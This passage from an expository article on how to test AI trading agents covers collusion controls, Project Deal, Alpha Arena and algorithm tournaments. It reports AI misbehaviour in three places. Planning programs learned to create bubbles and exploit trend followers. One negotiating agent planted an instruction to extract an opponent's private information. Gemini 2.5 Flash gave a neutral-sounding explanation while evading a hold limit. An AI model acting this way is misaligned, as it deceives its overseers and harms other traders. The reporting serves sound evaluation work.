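
Struski and colleagues object to inferring collusion from high prices, because a price above equilibrium is evidence of collusion only if non-colluding agents would have reached equilibrium. The language-model traders they tested often failed to. They similarly warn that one-cent undercutting is hard to distinguish from agents anchoring on the quotes they can see.

Their objection is strongest against studies that compare agents only with theory. When an experiment runs the same agents with and without messages, the difference in results does not depend on where the equilibrium lies. But this comparison can only reveal collusion that depends on messages. Sellers who can't write to one another can still coordinate through their asks, and a tester needs other controls to detect this.

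One way to test whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high is to give each seller new rivals in every round and hide how those rivals behaved before. A seller that never meets the same rival twice can't punish it for undercutting, so if prices stay just as high, punishment is probably not the reason. The tester should change only the sellers' identities and histories, because a different mix of values or costs could change prices by itself.

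Another test is to force one seller to cut its price for a single round and watch the others, much as Dou and colleagues did with larger orders. A reaction alone is weak evidence of collusion, because ordinary competitors also respond to a price cut. A ZIP trader, for example, lowers its margin when a rival undercuts it. If the other sellers were punishing the cut, they would lower their prices by more than they needed to win the next trade, lose money by doing so, and later return to the old price. Running the same test on ZIP traders would show how large a reaction to expect from a simple program that isn't colluding.

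Neither control would reveal biased learning, because a trader that has learned to avoid large orders will avoid them whoever its rivals are. To detect this, a tester can hold the rivals' behaviour fixed and try other strategies for the agent. If the agent could earn much more by competing harder, and its rivals do not retaliate, it is probably holding back by mistake.

### Exploiting trend followers

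The speculators described so far profit by trading less. In a second study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their programs the ability to plan, and the programs learned to manipulate prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the simulated market, which includes investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing. Knowledge at Wharton covered the research for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

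Speculators can profit from trend followers. Suppose an asset is worth $100 and each unit bought or sold moves the price by $0.20.

1. Speculators buy 10 units, which pushes the price from $100 to $102. They pay $101 per unit on average.
2. Trend followers see the rise and buy 20 units at an average of $104, which pushes the price to $106.
3. The speculators sell their 10 units at an average of $105 and make $40.

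The trend followers now hold 20 units that cost them $80 more than they are worth. The other $40 goes to whoever took the other side of these trades. The speculators could make money in the same way by first pushing the price down.

Speculators who try this together face two problems. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one backs out early and no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. According to Dou, the programs solved both problems with a more elaborate form of the threshold strategy, again without communicating, and settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when trend following was strong.

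Goldstein attributes the difference from the earlier study to planning. The simpler Q-learning programs only reacted to past results, whereas the new ones could anticipate how an order would affect later prices. When the asset's value rose, the new programs pushed the price above that value and then sold until the price fell back to it.

This manipulation makes prices more volatile, so a tester could detect a problem from a market-level statistic. The tester could not identify the cause from that statistic, since trend followers can also amplify a price rise that nobody planned. The tester could learn more by replacing the speculators with programs that place orders of the same sizes at random times. If the trend followers' losses fell sharply, the timing of the speculators' orders probably caused those losses.

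### Exploitation in a calm and efficient market

Collusion can also make a market look calmer. In the example with two speculators, competition raises the price by $8, while the partial collusion that the programs achieved would raise it by only $7 and earn the speculators 9% more at the other traders' expense. Someone with only a record of prices would see lower volatility, and would need to know the asset's true value to see that the price now falls $5 short of it instead of $4.

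Traders can exploit others without lowering the market's efficiency score. Suppose the five sellers in the metal market all ask $96, and the five buyers accept at once because they expect nothing better. Every possible trade takes place, so efficiency is 100%, and the price never changes, so volatility is zero. Each round produces a surplus of $100, and the sellers get $80 of it while the buyers get $20. At a price of $90, each side would get $50.

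The language-model sellers did not manage this. Under pressure from their chief executive, they got about $96 per lot, but they seem to have made only 23 of the 150 possible trades, an efficiency of about 15%. A tester would notice such a low score immediately.

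## Individual profit, luck and the division of gains

A client cannot use allocative efficiency to judge how well their own agent traded, because it doesn't measure how traders divide the surplus. If the six buyers with the highest values and the six sellers with the lowest costs in Smith's 22-trader market all trade at $2.00, each side gains $3.75 in total. If each buyer pays their full value, efficiency is still 100%, but the sellers gain the whole $7.50 and the buyer with a value of $3.25 earns nothing instead of $1.25.

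### Comparing profits with equilibrium

Gode and Sunder's 1993 paper used a second statistic for this, profit dispersion, which compares each trader's profit with what that trader would have earned in competitive equilibrium. If trader *i* earns *a*ᵢ and would have earned π ᵢ in equilibrium, then for *n* traders

profit dispersion = √( Σ(*a*ᵢ – πᵢ)² / *n* )

Profit dispersion is zero when all six trades take place at $2.00, and about 56 cents when every buyer pays their full value. When a price is above equilibrium, the seller gains what the buyer loses, so both end up equally far from their equilibrium profits. As long as the people who trade are those who would trade at equilibrium, profit dispersion therefore depends only on how far prices are from equilibrium.

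The measure also counts traders who miss out when the wrong people trade. If the buyer with a value of $1.75 pays $1.70 for a unit that should have gone to the buyer with a value of $2.25, the sum includes the displaced buyer's lost 25 cents, the other buyer's unexpected gain of 5 cents and the seller's lost 30 cents.

Random traders look worse by this standard than by efficiency. Their prices are much more dispersed than those of experienced people, so their individual profits will tend to be further from equilibrium. In a symmetric market, a program that overpays in one period may get a bargain in the next. In the earlier market with 10 buyers and 15 sellers, these gains and losses do not average out, because the average price stays well above equilibrium and the buyers earn less in every period than they would at the equilibrium price.

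LiCalzi and colleagues used the same comparison as a criterion for designing markets. A trader's competitive share is the profit they would make by trading at the equilibrium price, and a market offers better "traders' protection" the more it helps traders earn that share. Among the resampling rules that were about equally efficient in their simulations, those based on a price band protected traders better than those that cleared the order book with a fixed probability. A market designer can therefore sometimes improve the division of gains with little loss of efficiency, even if every trader quotes at random.

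The competitive share is a harsh standard of fairness in some markets. The 15 sellers in the example have a competitive share of zero, so a market that gave them half of the surplus would score badly. The share is more useful as a baseline for judging agents. In Smith's market, a buyer with a value of $3.25 should earn $1.25, while a buyer with a value of $2.25 should earn only $0.25. A contest that ranked agents by raw profit would therefore mostly reward those that were assigned good values.

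### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes a week-long market at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 employees who had volunteered. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Everyone had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language without consulting the people they represented.

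Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

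The mixed runs amount to a replacement test with a weaker model in place of a random trader. Having Opus instead of Haiku made these differences:

| | Estimated effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

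The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

An efficiency score would miss the effects on price, because any extra money an Opus seller gets comes from its buyer. These effects would also nearly cancel if everybody upgraded, since by these estimates switching both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the price of an item by only 23 cents. The extra deals may have created new surplus, since both sides expected to gain from them. But in a mixed market, Opus agents may have got to some of those deals before Haiku agents did.

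One of Anthropic's comparisons probably overstates Opus's advantage. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, so much of it probably reflects differences in the items traded. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose their own deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate how much better it bargained.

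The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but not significantly so. At Anthropic's request, they also ranked their results from the four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

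The fairness ratings support Anthropic's conclusion better than the rankings do, because rankings from only 28 people can't rule out a real preference. Even if 70% of all users preferred what Opus got them, a sample of this size would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. Still, these participants saw the results of all four runs side by side, whereas someone who sells a bike for $38 through an ordinary service doesn't find out that they could have got $65.

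Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help either. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

### Agents that misjudge what their clients want

An agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Smith's volunteers and Gode and Sunder's programs could not make this mistake because the experimenters had assigned them exact values for the goods they traded.

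Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well AI agents understood the preferences of the people they traded for. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

Anthropic considers this accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would give 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. If an agent swaps one book for another because it thinks its client would prefer the second, and the pair is typical, the client would be worse off 39% of the time. Such an agent follows the no-loss rule according to its own estimate of the client's preferences but often breaks it according to the client's actual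 preferences.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well on the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A tester needs to ask the clients for their own rankings to detect this shortfall, because if efficiency is calculated from the agents' rankings, every mistaken swap counts as a gain.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Tough agents did slightly better than others, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report on a *Financial Times* story. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could get one. This is a failure if agents are judged by profit, but some clients would approve. One Project Deal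 participant had asked for an agent that colleagues would think of as nice and "not a haggler".

凤凰网 also describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases. In one, an agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information by planting an instruction in the conversation. If a seller in Smith's market learned this way that a buyer's value was $3.25, it could ask for $3.24 and take nearly all the gain from the trade without changing the efficiency score.

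Groups can also earn similar totals in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian programs customised for the same bargaining games. Groups of people and groups of language models earned about the same total surplus, although the language models made more conservative offers. The Bayesian programs earned the most and proposed aggressive trades, which the other players often rejected.

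### Live contests with real prices

On a real exchange, nobody can calculate a trader's competitive share, so public contests between AI agents usually rank them by profit or by return adjusted for risk. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes this contest, Alpha Arena. The models traded futures on six cryptocurrencies, which let them bet on rises or falls and use leverage to take positions larger than their accounts. Every two to three minutes they received prices and technical indicators, but no news, and decided whether to open a position, close one or do nothing.

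The first season lasted 17 days. Two published sets of results agree on the winners but not the losers. One comes from 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contest. The other follows from the closing balances that Nof1's founder shared, listed in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| | Return in 新浪网 | Return from balances in ForkLog |
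|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | –30.8% | –42.0% |
| Grok 4 | –45.3% | –57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | –56.7% | –45.6% |
| GPT-5 | –62.7% | –58.7% |

新浪网 points out that the season had no Bitcoin benchmark for the same period. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of a return came from the model's decisions and how much from the market.

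While the season was still running, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that it did not intend to name a permanent best model from a single run. Rankings had changed from one run to another, and returns could change quickly within a run. According to the trading log that Nof1 published for Claude, its account was up 2.6% on the morning of 19 October and up 23% within 16 hours, slightly more than Qwen's eventual winning return. Two weeks later, Claude had lost at least 30% of its starting money.

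In the next season, in November and December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares instead of cryptocurrencies. Each model traded under four sets of conditions, with a separate $10,000 account for each. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% over all four conditions. Qwen made 1,418 trades in one of the new tests, compared with only 43 in the season it won.

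Other contests show a similar pattern. The research blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that at least one model made a profit in each, but the median model did so in only two, according to Awesome Capital's *wall street keeps testing ai traders* (2026). Even when most models lose, a profitable winner is weak evidence of skill. If each of eight models had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that most public experiments are still too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

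*Agent Market Arena* made the comparison with buying and holding that Alpha Arena lacked. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, report its first two months. They tested four agent frameworks, which are ways of organising a language model's memory, roles and decisions, in combination with five models. The agents made one decision a day for each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies, using simulated portfolios and live prices. These are some of the returns for InvestorAgent, the simplest framework:

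| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 46.9% | –6.9% | 0.7% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 3.8% | –3.3% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4o | 33.0% | –5.3% | –1.2% |
| InvestorAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.6% | –13.9% | –2.8% |

Only two of these nine results beat buying and holding, and both were for BioMarin, whose share price was falling. Anyone who had kept part of their money out of BioMarin would also have lost less than a buy-and-hold investor, without any skill at timing trades.

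Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents show "genuine reasoning ability" and that the framework matters more than the model. The published scoring formula complicates both claims because it leaves out trading costs and gives an agent no return on days when it holds, even though the researchers define holding as keeping the current position.

### How long it takes to detect skill

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. An investment with an average excess return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 10% has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.

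If returns in different years are independent, the average over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*, where σ is the yearly standard deviation. Dividing the average excess return μ by this error gives the t-value, which measures how clearly the result stands out from zero:

t = μ / (σ/√*T*) = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers often treat a t-value of about 2 as the threshold for statistical significance. The table gives the expected t-value for a trader with a given true Sharpe ratio.

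| Yearly Sharpe ratio | After 17 days | After two months | Time needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 year |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | About 5 months |

After four years, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has only about a 50% chance of a t-value above 2, because luck lowers the result as often as it raises it. Seventeen days is far too short a test for any of these traders.

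The apparent exception is InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1, whose Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla gives a t-value of about 2.6 after two months. This mostly reflects a steady rise in Tesla's share price, since buying and holding the share had a ratio of 6.00 and a t-value of about 2.4. To show skill, the agent would need to beat buying and holding by a clear margin, but it earned about six percentage points less. Its returns were less volatile, but a difference of 0.47 between two Sharpe ratios is small after two months.

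The winner of a contest can also look skilled through luck alone. If six traders have no skill and their results come independently from the same normal distribution, their average result will be close to the distribution's mean, but the best result will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above it. With 32 traders, the figure is about 2.07.

Qwen won the first season of Alpha Arena with a return about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six models, whichever set of results one uses. That is close to what luck alone would produce for the winner, though the calculation is rough because the models took different risks and traded in the same market. Qwen may have been skilled, but its victory is very weak evidence of it.

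A short contest also makes it hard to find out what good traders have in common. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 models over 50 days of live trading and found that models ranked highly for general conversation did not necessarily trade better. General ability may be of little use in trading, but 50 days of returns contain so much luck that it could easily hide a moderate relationship.

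Bad trading can show up faster than good trading, because a trader pays costs on every trade, whichever way the market moves. Suppose opening and closing a position costs 0.1% of its size, and an agent always takes positions ten times the size of its account. Each round trip then costs 1% of the account, and 50 of them would consume about 40% of it. In Nof1's early trials, agents traded too often and fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still made 238 trades in the first season. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* found, in six weeks of live currency trading, that more frequent trading did not necessarily lead to better results.

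Habits are easier to measure than skill because a model makes thousands of decisions in a few weeks. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions and Claude rarely bet on falling prices. It also found faults that a ranking by profit would not show. Several models misread price lists that began with the most recent price, even when the prompt explained the order. In a trial that allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complaints about the limit in its reasoning, submitted a change of plan with a neutral explanation, and then went back to holding.

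### Random trading as a control for profit

Random trading can serve as a control for profit as well as for efficiency. It shows how much an agent would have earned or lost if its decisions had contained no information about future prices.

The control has to take risks similar to the agent's. In Agent Market Arena, a program that bought or sold Tesla with equal probability each day would have had an expected return of zero while the share rose 47%, so almost any agent that mostly bought would have beaten it. A fairer control would own the share on as many days as the agent did, but choose those days at random. If the agent was invested on 80% of the days, this control would typically earn about 36%. GPT-4.1's return of 40.8% would then be slightly better than the control's, and GPT-4o's 33.0% slightly worse.

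For Alpha Arena, a tester could take Gemini's 238 trades, keep their sizes, leverage and durations, and move them to random times. Repeating this 10,000 times with the same fees would produce a distribution of returns for traders that behaved like Gemini but timed their trades at random. If Gemini's loss fell in the middle of that distribution, overtrading and leverage would be enough to explain it. If nearly all the random versions lost less, Gemini's timing was probably bad as well. The exchange records trades publicly, so outsiders could run this test.

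The test can detect different things depending on what the tester randomises. Moving the trades to random times, while keeping their direction, tests the agent's timing. Randomising whether each trade bets on a rise or a fall also tests its choice of direction. An agent that happened to bet only on rises during a boom would do well compared with trades in random directions, but not necessarily compared with the same bets placed at random times.

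Economists have used such controls to test human investors and simple trading rules. In 2010, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French simulated thousands of histories for US mutual funds, assuming that no fund had any skill, and compared the spread of simulated results with the actual spread. They concluded that few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. In 2013, Alessio Biondo and three co-authors compared standard technical trading rules with random trading on several stock indices. The rules sometimes beat random trading over short periods, but over long periods they did no better on average and were much more volatile.

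A contest with several agents needs a stricter threshold. An unskilled agent has a 5% chance of beating 95% of its random controls. If six unskilled agents enter and their results are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will do so. The organiser can allow for this by simulating whole contests between random traders and comparing the real winner with the winners of those contests.

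### Repeating the market

One reply is that 17 days are too short only because a live market can't be rerun. In a simulated market, a tester can repeat the experiment until luck averages out. If an agent's advantage over its control is a tenth of a standard deviation per run, 400 independent runs give an expected t-value of 2. A simulator might run four years of trading in a few hours.

A simulator also lets the tester remove sources of luck one by one. In Smith's market, each agent could take a turn with every value and cost, so that none benefits from being the buyer who values a unit at $3.25. Anthropic did something similar in Project Deal, where the same people offered the same goods in several runs. It could therefore compare what the same item sold for with different models, and 69 participants were enough to detect an advantage of less than $3.

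Running many copies of an agent on a live exchange at the same time is much less useful. A hundred copies of Qwen would show how much its decisions vary by chance, and perhaps that its 43 trades were unusual for it. But they would all face the same 17 days of prices. If the model tends to bet on rising prices and prices happen to rise, most of the copies will profit.

Old prices offer more variety, but a language model's training data may include what happened next, so a purchase just before a famous rally may reflect memorization. Testers can avoid this by using only prices from after the model's training, which again leaves them with a short history, or by generating artificial prices. Results from artificial prices depend on whether the generator reproduces the patterns a good trader could exploit in a real market. If simulated prices reverse too often, 400 runs will reliably identify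 the agent that is best at betting on reversals, even if another agent would trade better in a real market.

Repeated experiments can therefore establish that one agent is better than another in a particular artificial market, and more runs give more statistical confidence in that result. But more runs cannot correct for differences between that market and the real one. Project Deal was partly realistic because it used real people and real belongings, but the participants were volunteers from one company who knew they were dealing with colleagues. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Agents that trade for businesses may face opponents with much stronger reasons to exploit them.

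## What a market-level result can establish about an agent

The argument for ignoring market-level results when testing AI agents has four steps:

1. Traders without intelligence produce a certain result in a certain market.
2. A result that unintelligent traders also produce is weak evidence of intelligence.
3. That result, in that market, is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.
4. Market-level results are therefore uninformative about agents.

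The first three steps hold for near-perfect efficiency in the auction that Gode and Sunder used in 1993. They do not hold for the same efficiency in an auction without resampling, where random traders realise only about half of the surplus. They also do not hold for price dispersion that keeps falling from period to period, because traders without memory cannot produce it. The fourth step generalises from one result in one market to every result in every market, which the first three steps do not support.

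### How much one result is worth

A short calculation shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose a tester thinks a group of traders is equally likely to be skilled or random. If skilled traders produce a result in a fraction *s* of runs and random traders in a fraction *r*, then seeing the result once changes the probability of skill to *s*/(*s* + *r*). The fractions in this table are invented:

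| Result of one run | Random traders | Skilled traders | Probability of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of at least 95% | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Efficiency below 95% | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Prices converge over several periods | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| Prices do not converge | 95% | 10% | 10% |

High efficiency barely changes the tester's mind, while converging prices nearly settle the matter. Repetition can make up for a weak test, but it takes a lot of it. If the traders really are skilled, one run of the price test provides as much evidence on average as about 140 independent runs of the efficiency test. (This measures evidence by the logarithm of *s*/*r*, averaged over the results that skilled traders would produce.)

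The calculation allows for only two kinds of trader, skilled and random. Suppose the tester adds a third kind, simple learning programs such as ZIP, assumes that their prices also converge in 90% of runs, and starts with a probability of one third for each kind. After prices converge, the probabilities are about 49% for skilled traders, 49% for simple programs, and just under 3% for random traders. A comparison with random traders can therefore rule out randomness, but the tester would also need a comparison with ZIP to get evidence that the agent is cleverer than ZIP.

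The strength of the evidence also depends on how finely the tester measures efficiency. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) simulated markets of ten buyers and ten sellers, 400 times with ZI-C traders and 400 times with belief-learning programs. Efficiency averaged 95.7% for the random traders and 99.2% for the learning programs, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 68% of the random markets and nearly all of the learning ones score above 95%. If a tester initially considers random and learning traders equally likely, a score above 95% raises the probability of learning to only 59%. About 4% of the random markets and 91% of the learning ones score above 98.5%, so a score above that mark raises the probability to 96%. A report that the market was efficient is therefore poor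 evidence of learning, but an exact score can be good evidence if the tester knows how random traders' scores vary in the same market.

### Four questions an evaluator may be asking

People who test a trading agent rarely want to know only whether it is intelligent. They may have any of these questions, which call for different measures:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the market work? | Efficiency, price dispersion and spread, whatever produces them |
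| Is this agent competent? | Its profit compared with that of a control in the same position, in several markets |
| Is it honest? | Its orders, messages and reports to its client, compared with what it knew and did |
| Is it safe beside many copies of itself? | Market-level results as the number of copies grows and all of them receive the same shock |

An efficient market can contain incompetent traders. ZI-C traders realise nearly the whole surplus in many markets where all the traders are ZI-C, but they do badly against better traders. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, put them into markets with three kinds of learning program. On average, the ZI-C traders earned only 58% of the profit that their values and costs should have allowed. A client would care about that figure, but measuring a market of only ZI-C traders would not reveal it.

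An agent's profit can't establish that it trades honestly, because dishonest trading is often profitable. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders that it intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Evidence of spoofing can appear in an order log as large orders that the agent repeatedly withdrew just before anyone could fill them. ZI-C traders do not look at the order book, so a spoofer cannot deceive them. An agent that had learned to spoof might therefore have no reason to do it in a market full of ZI-C traders.

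The question about copies is a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument, because it concerns a property of the agent that the tester has to measure at the market level.

### The replacement test

Ladley quotes Cason and Friedman's view that zero intelligence is the natural null hypothesis for judging a more complicated model. A replacement test puts this into practice:

1. Fix the trading rules, the values and costs, and the number of chances that each trader has to quote.
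2. Run the market with the AI agents, and record efficiency and prices as well as each agent's profit and orders.
3. Put a ZI-C trader in one agent's place, with the same value or cost, and run the market again.
4. Replace all the agents with ZI-C traders and run it again.
5. Repeat the replacements with a simple learning program.
6. Repeat everything many times with different random numbers.

Replacing all the agents with random (ZI-C) traders shows what the group contributes beyond the trading rules, while replacing one agent shows how much of its extra profit is new surplus and how much comes from other traders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in Smith's market earns $0.90 per round and total surplus is $7.30. When a ZI-C trader takes its place, that trader earns $0.60 and total surplus is $7.20. The agent earns $0.30 more than the ZI-C trader, of which $0.10 is new surplus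 and $0.20 comes out of other traders' profits.

The last step matters because chance can change a market's course. Saxena and colleagues ran mixed markets that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, and saw bubbles in some of them.

Reusing the same seed in both halves of a comparison removes much of this luck, but only if replacing one agent leaves the other agents' random numbers unchanged. If all traders draw from one sequence and the replacement uses one more number than the original agent, every later trader gets different draws. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) presents a market simulator that gives each agent its own sequence, so when a tester changes one agent, the others behave differently only if the market around them has changed. Language models add randomness that a tester often cannot fix in advance, so markets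 full of them need more runs.

The control also has to resemble the agent in ways unrelated to skill, such as how often it trades. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a language-model agent lost more than a random agent on prediction markets, mainly because it traded more. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how often the language model traded than of how well it forecast.

### Changing the market

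Results from a single market can overstate or understate an agent's ability, so the tester should also vary the market. Niu and colleagues did this by adding one rule to their auction. The exchange estimated the equilibrium price from recent trades, then rejected bids below the estimate and asks above it.

| | Ordinary rules | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, ZI-C traders | 95.7% | 93.3% |
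| Efficiency, belief-learning programs | 99.2% | 84.6% |
| Price dispersion (α), ZI-C traders | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Price dispersion (α), belief-learning programs | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The extra rule reversed the ranking by efficiency. Niu and colleagues suggest that the learning programs ran out of time because they adjusted too slowly after the exchange rejected their quotes. Random traders' quotes did not depend on their earlier ones, so the rejections hurt them less. The learning programs' efficiency varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 26 points. It returned to 99.2% when the exchange accepted quotes up to 20 on the wrong side of its estimate.

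The tester can change supply and demand just as easily. Adding $0.70 to every value and cost in Smith's market raises the equilibrium price to $2.70, and a model that has memorized the original experiment may keep quoting near $2.00. If the tester makes supply and demand asymmetric, agents whose prices still settle at equilibrium must be doing something that ZI-C traders do not.

### Tournaments of trading algorithms

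An agent's profit depends on its rivals as well as on the market's rules. Researchers studying trading algorithms took years to recognize this. By 2008, published papers had established a ranking of four programs. Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which estimates the equilibrium price and adjusts how eagerly it trades, ranked first. GDX, IBM's extension of the belief-learning program, was second, followed by ZIP and ZI-C.

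The experiments behind this ranking used only a few mixes of traders. In a one-in-many test, one trader uses a different program from everyone else. In a balanced-group test, half the traders use each of two programs, and each trader is matched with one who has the same value or cost but uses the other program. IBM's researchers considered the balanced test the fairest, but it covers only one of many possible mixes.

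In a 2015 master's thesis, Vach tried other mixes of trading algorithms. Snashall and Cliff report that a single ZIP trader among five AA traders earned 99.5% of its expected profit, while the AA traders earned 88.5% of theirs. Vach also tested AA, GDX and ZIP together in 25 mixes. GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in 1.

Snashall and Cliff then ran more than a million simulated sessions, covering every mix of four programs in markets of 32 traders. Even the choice of the weakest competitor affected which program won. In one set of simple markets, AA averaged 99.7% and GDX 98.9% when ZIP was among their rivals. When ZI-C replaced ZIP, GDX led by 95.8% to 95.1%. These margins are small, but the original papers based their claims for AA on leads of similar size.

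The simulator turned out to matter even more. Cliff and Rollins (2020), in *Methods Matter*, compared six programs in pairs, in markets of 20 buyers and 20 sellers. They tested all 19 mixes of each pair, from one trader against 19 on each side of the market to the reverse, and ran 1,000 sessions per mix. A program won a session if its traders earned more on average than the others. Cliff and Rollins repeated the whole tournament with a fixed and a moving equilibrium price, and in two simulators. The sequential simulator stops the market while a program calculates its next quote. In the parallel one, the market carries on, so a slow program can miss a trade. The table shows how often GDX won:

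| GDX against | Sequential, fixed equilibrium | Parallel, fixed equilibrium | Sequential, moving equilibrium | Parallel, moving equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZI-C | 72% | 56% | 58% | 46% |
| ZIP | 83% | 45% | 68% | 26% |
| AA | 40% | 49% | 19% | 54% |
| Giveaway | 65% | 41% | 42% | 29% |

GDX beats every rival except AA in the first column, which is closest to the older experiments. In the last column, which is closest to a real exchange, it loses to the random traders, ZI-C, more often than it beats them. The figures pool all the mixes and count wins regardless of size, so GDX could have lost most sessions to ZI-C and still earned more in total.

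Giveaway always quotes its own reservation value, but it can still profit because a trade takes place at the price of the earlier quote. A Giveaway buyer with a value of $3.25 bids $3.25. If a seller is already asking $2.10, the buyer pays $2.10 and earns $1.15. If the buyer's bid is already in the book when a seller accepts it, the buyer pays $3.25 and earns nothing.

Another of the six programs, Shaver, improves the best quote by the smallest permitted step, much as GPT-5.4 tended to do in the experiments by Struski and colleagues. Shaver beat GDX in 60% of sessions in the sequential simulator with a fixed equilibrium, but in only 14% in the parallel one with a moving equilibrium. Cliff and Rollins call Shaver parasitic because it relies on other traders to set a price that it can improve on. In a market made up entirely of such traders, nobody sets that price. GPT-5.4's low efficiency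 among copies of itself therefore does not show how much it would earn against other traders, and it might do well against rivals that quote boldly.

### Searching for a strategy that beats the agent

A tournament includes only the rivals that somebody thought to enter. Empirical game-theoretic analysis extends it by looking for better ones. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method, which works as follows:

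1. Choose a small set of strategies, such as an AI agent, ZIP and ZI-C.
2. Simulate different mixes of them many times and record the average profit of each strategy in each mix.
3. Look for an equilibrium, a mix in which no trader could earn more by switching alone to another strategy in the set.
4. Search for a new strategy that earns more against that mix, for instance by training a program with reinforcement learning.
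5. Add the new strategy to the set and start again.

The most that any one trader could gain by switching is the regret of a mix. At an equilibrium it is zero. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders who take part in three auctions, one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of those already won. After 10,000 simulations of each mix, the average profits were:

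| Fraction that all three bid | Profit of each | One switches to 0.3 | One switches to 0.5 | One switches to 0.7 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | – | 44.2 | 28.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36.8 | 36.9 | – | 25.6 | 0.1 |
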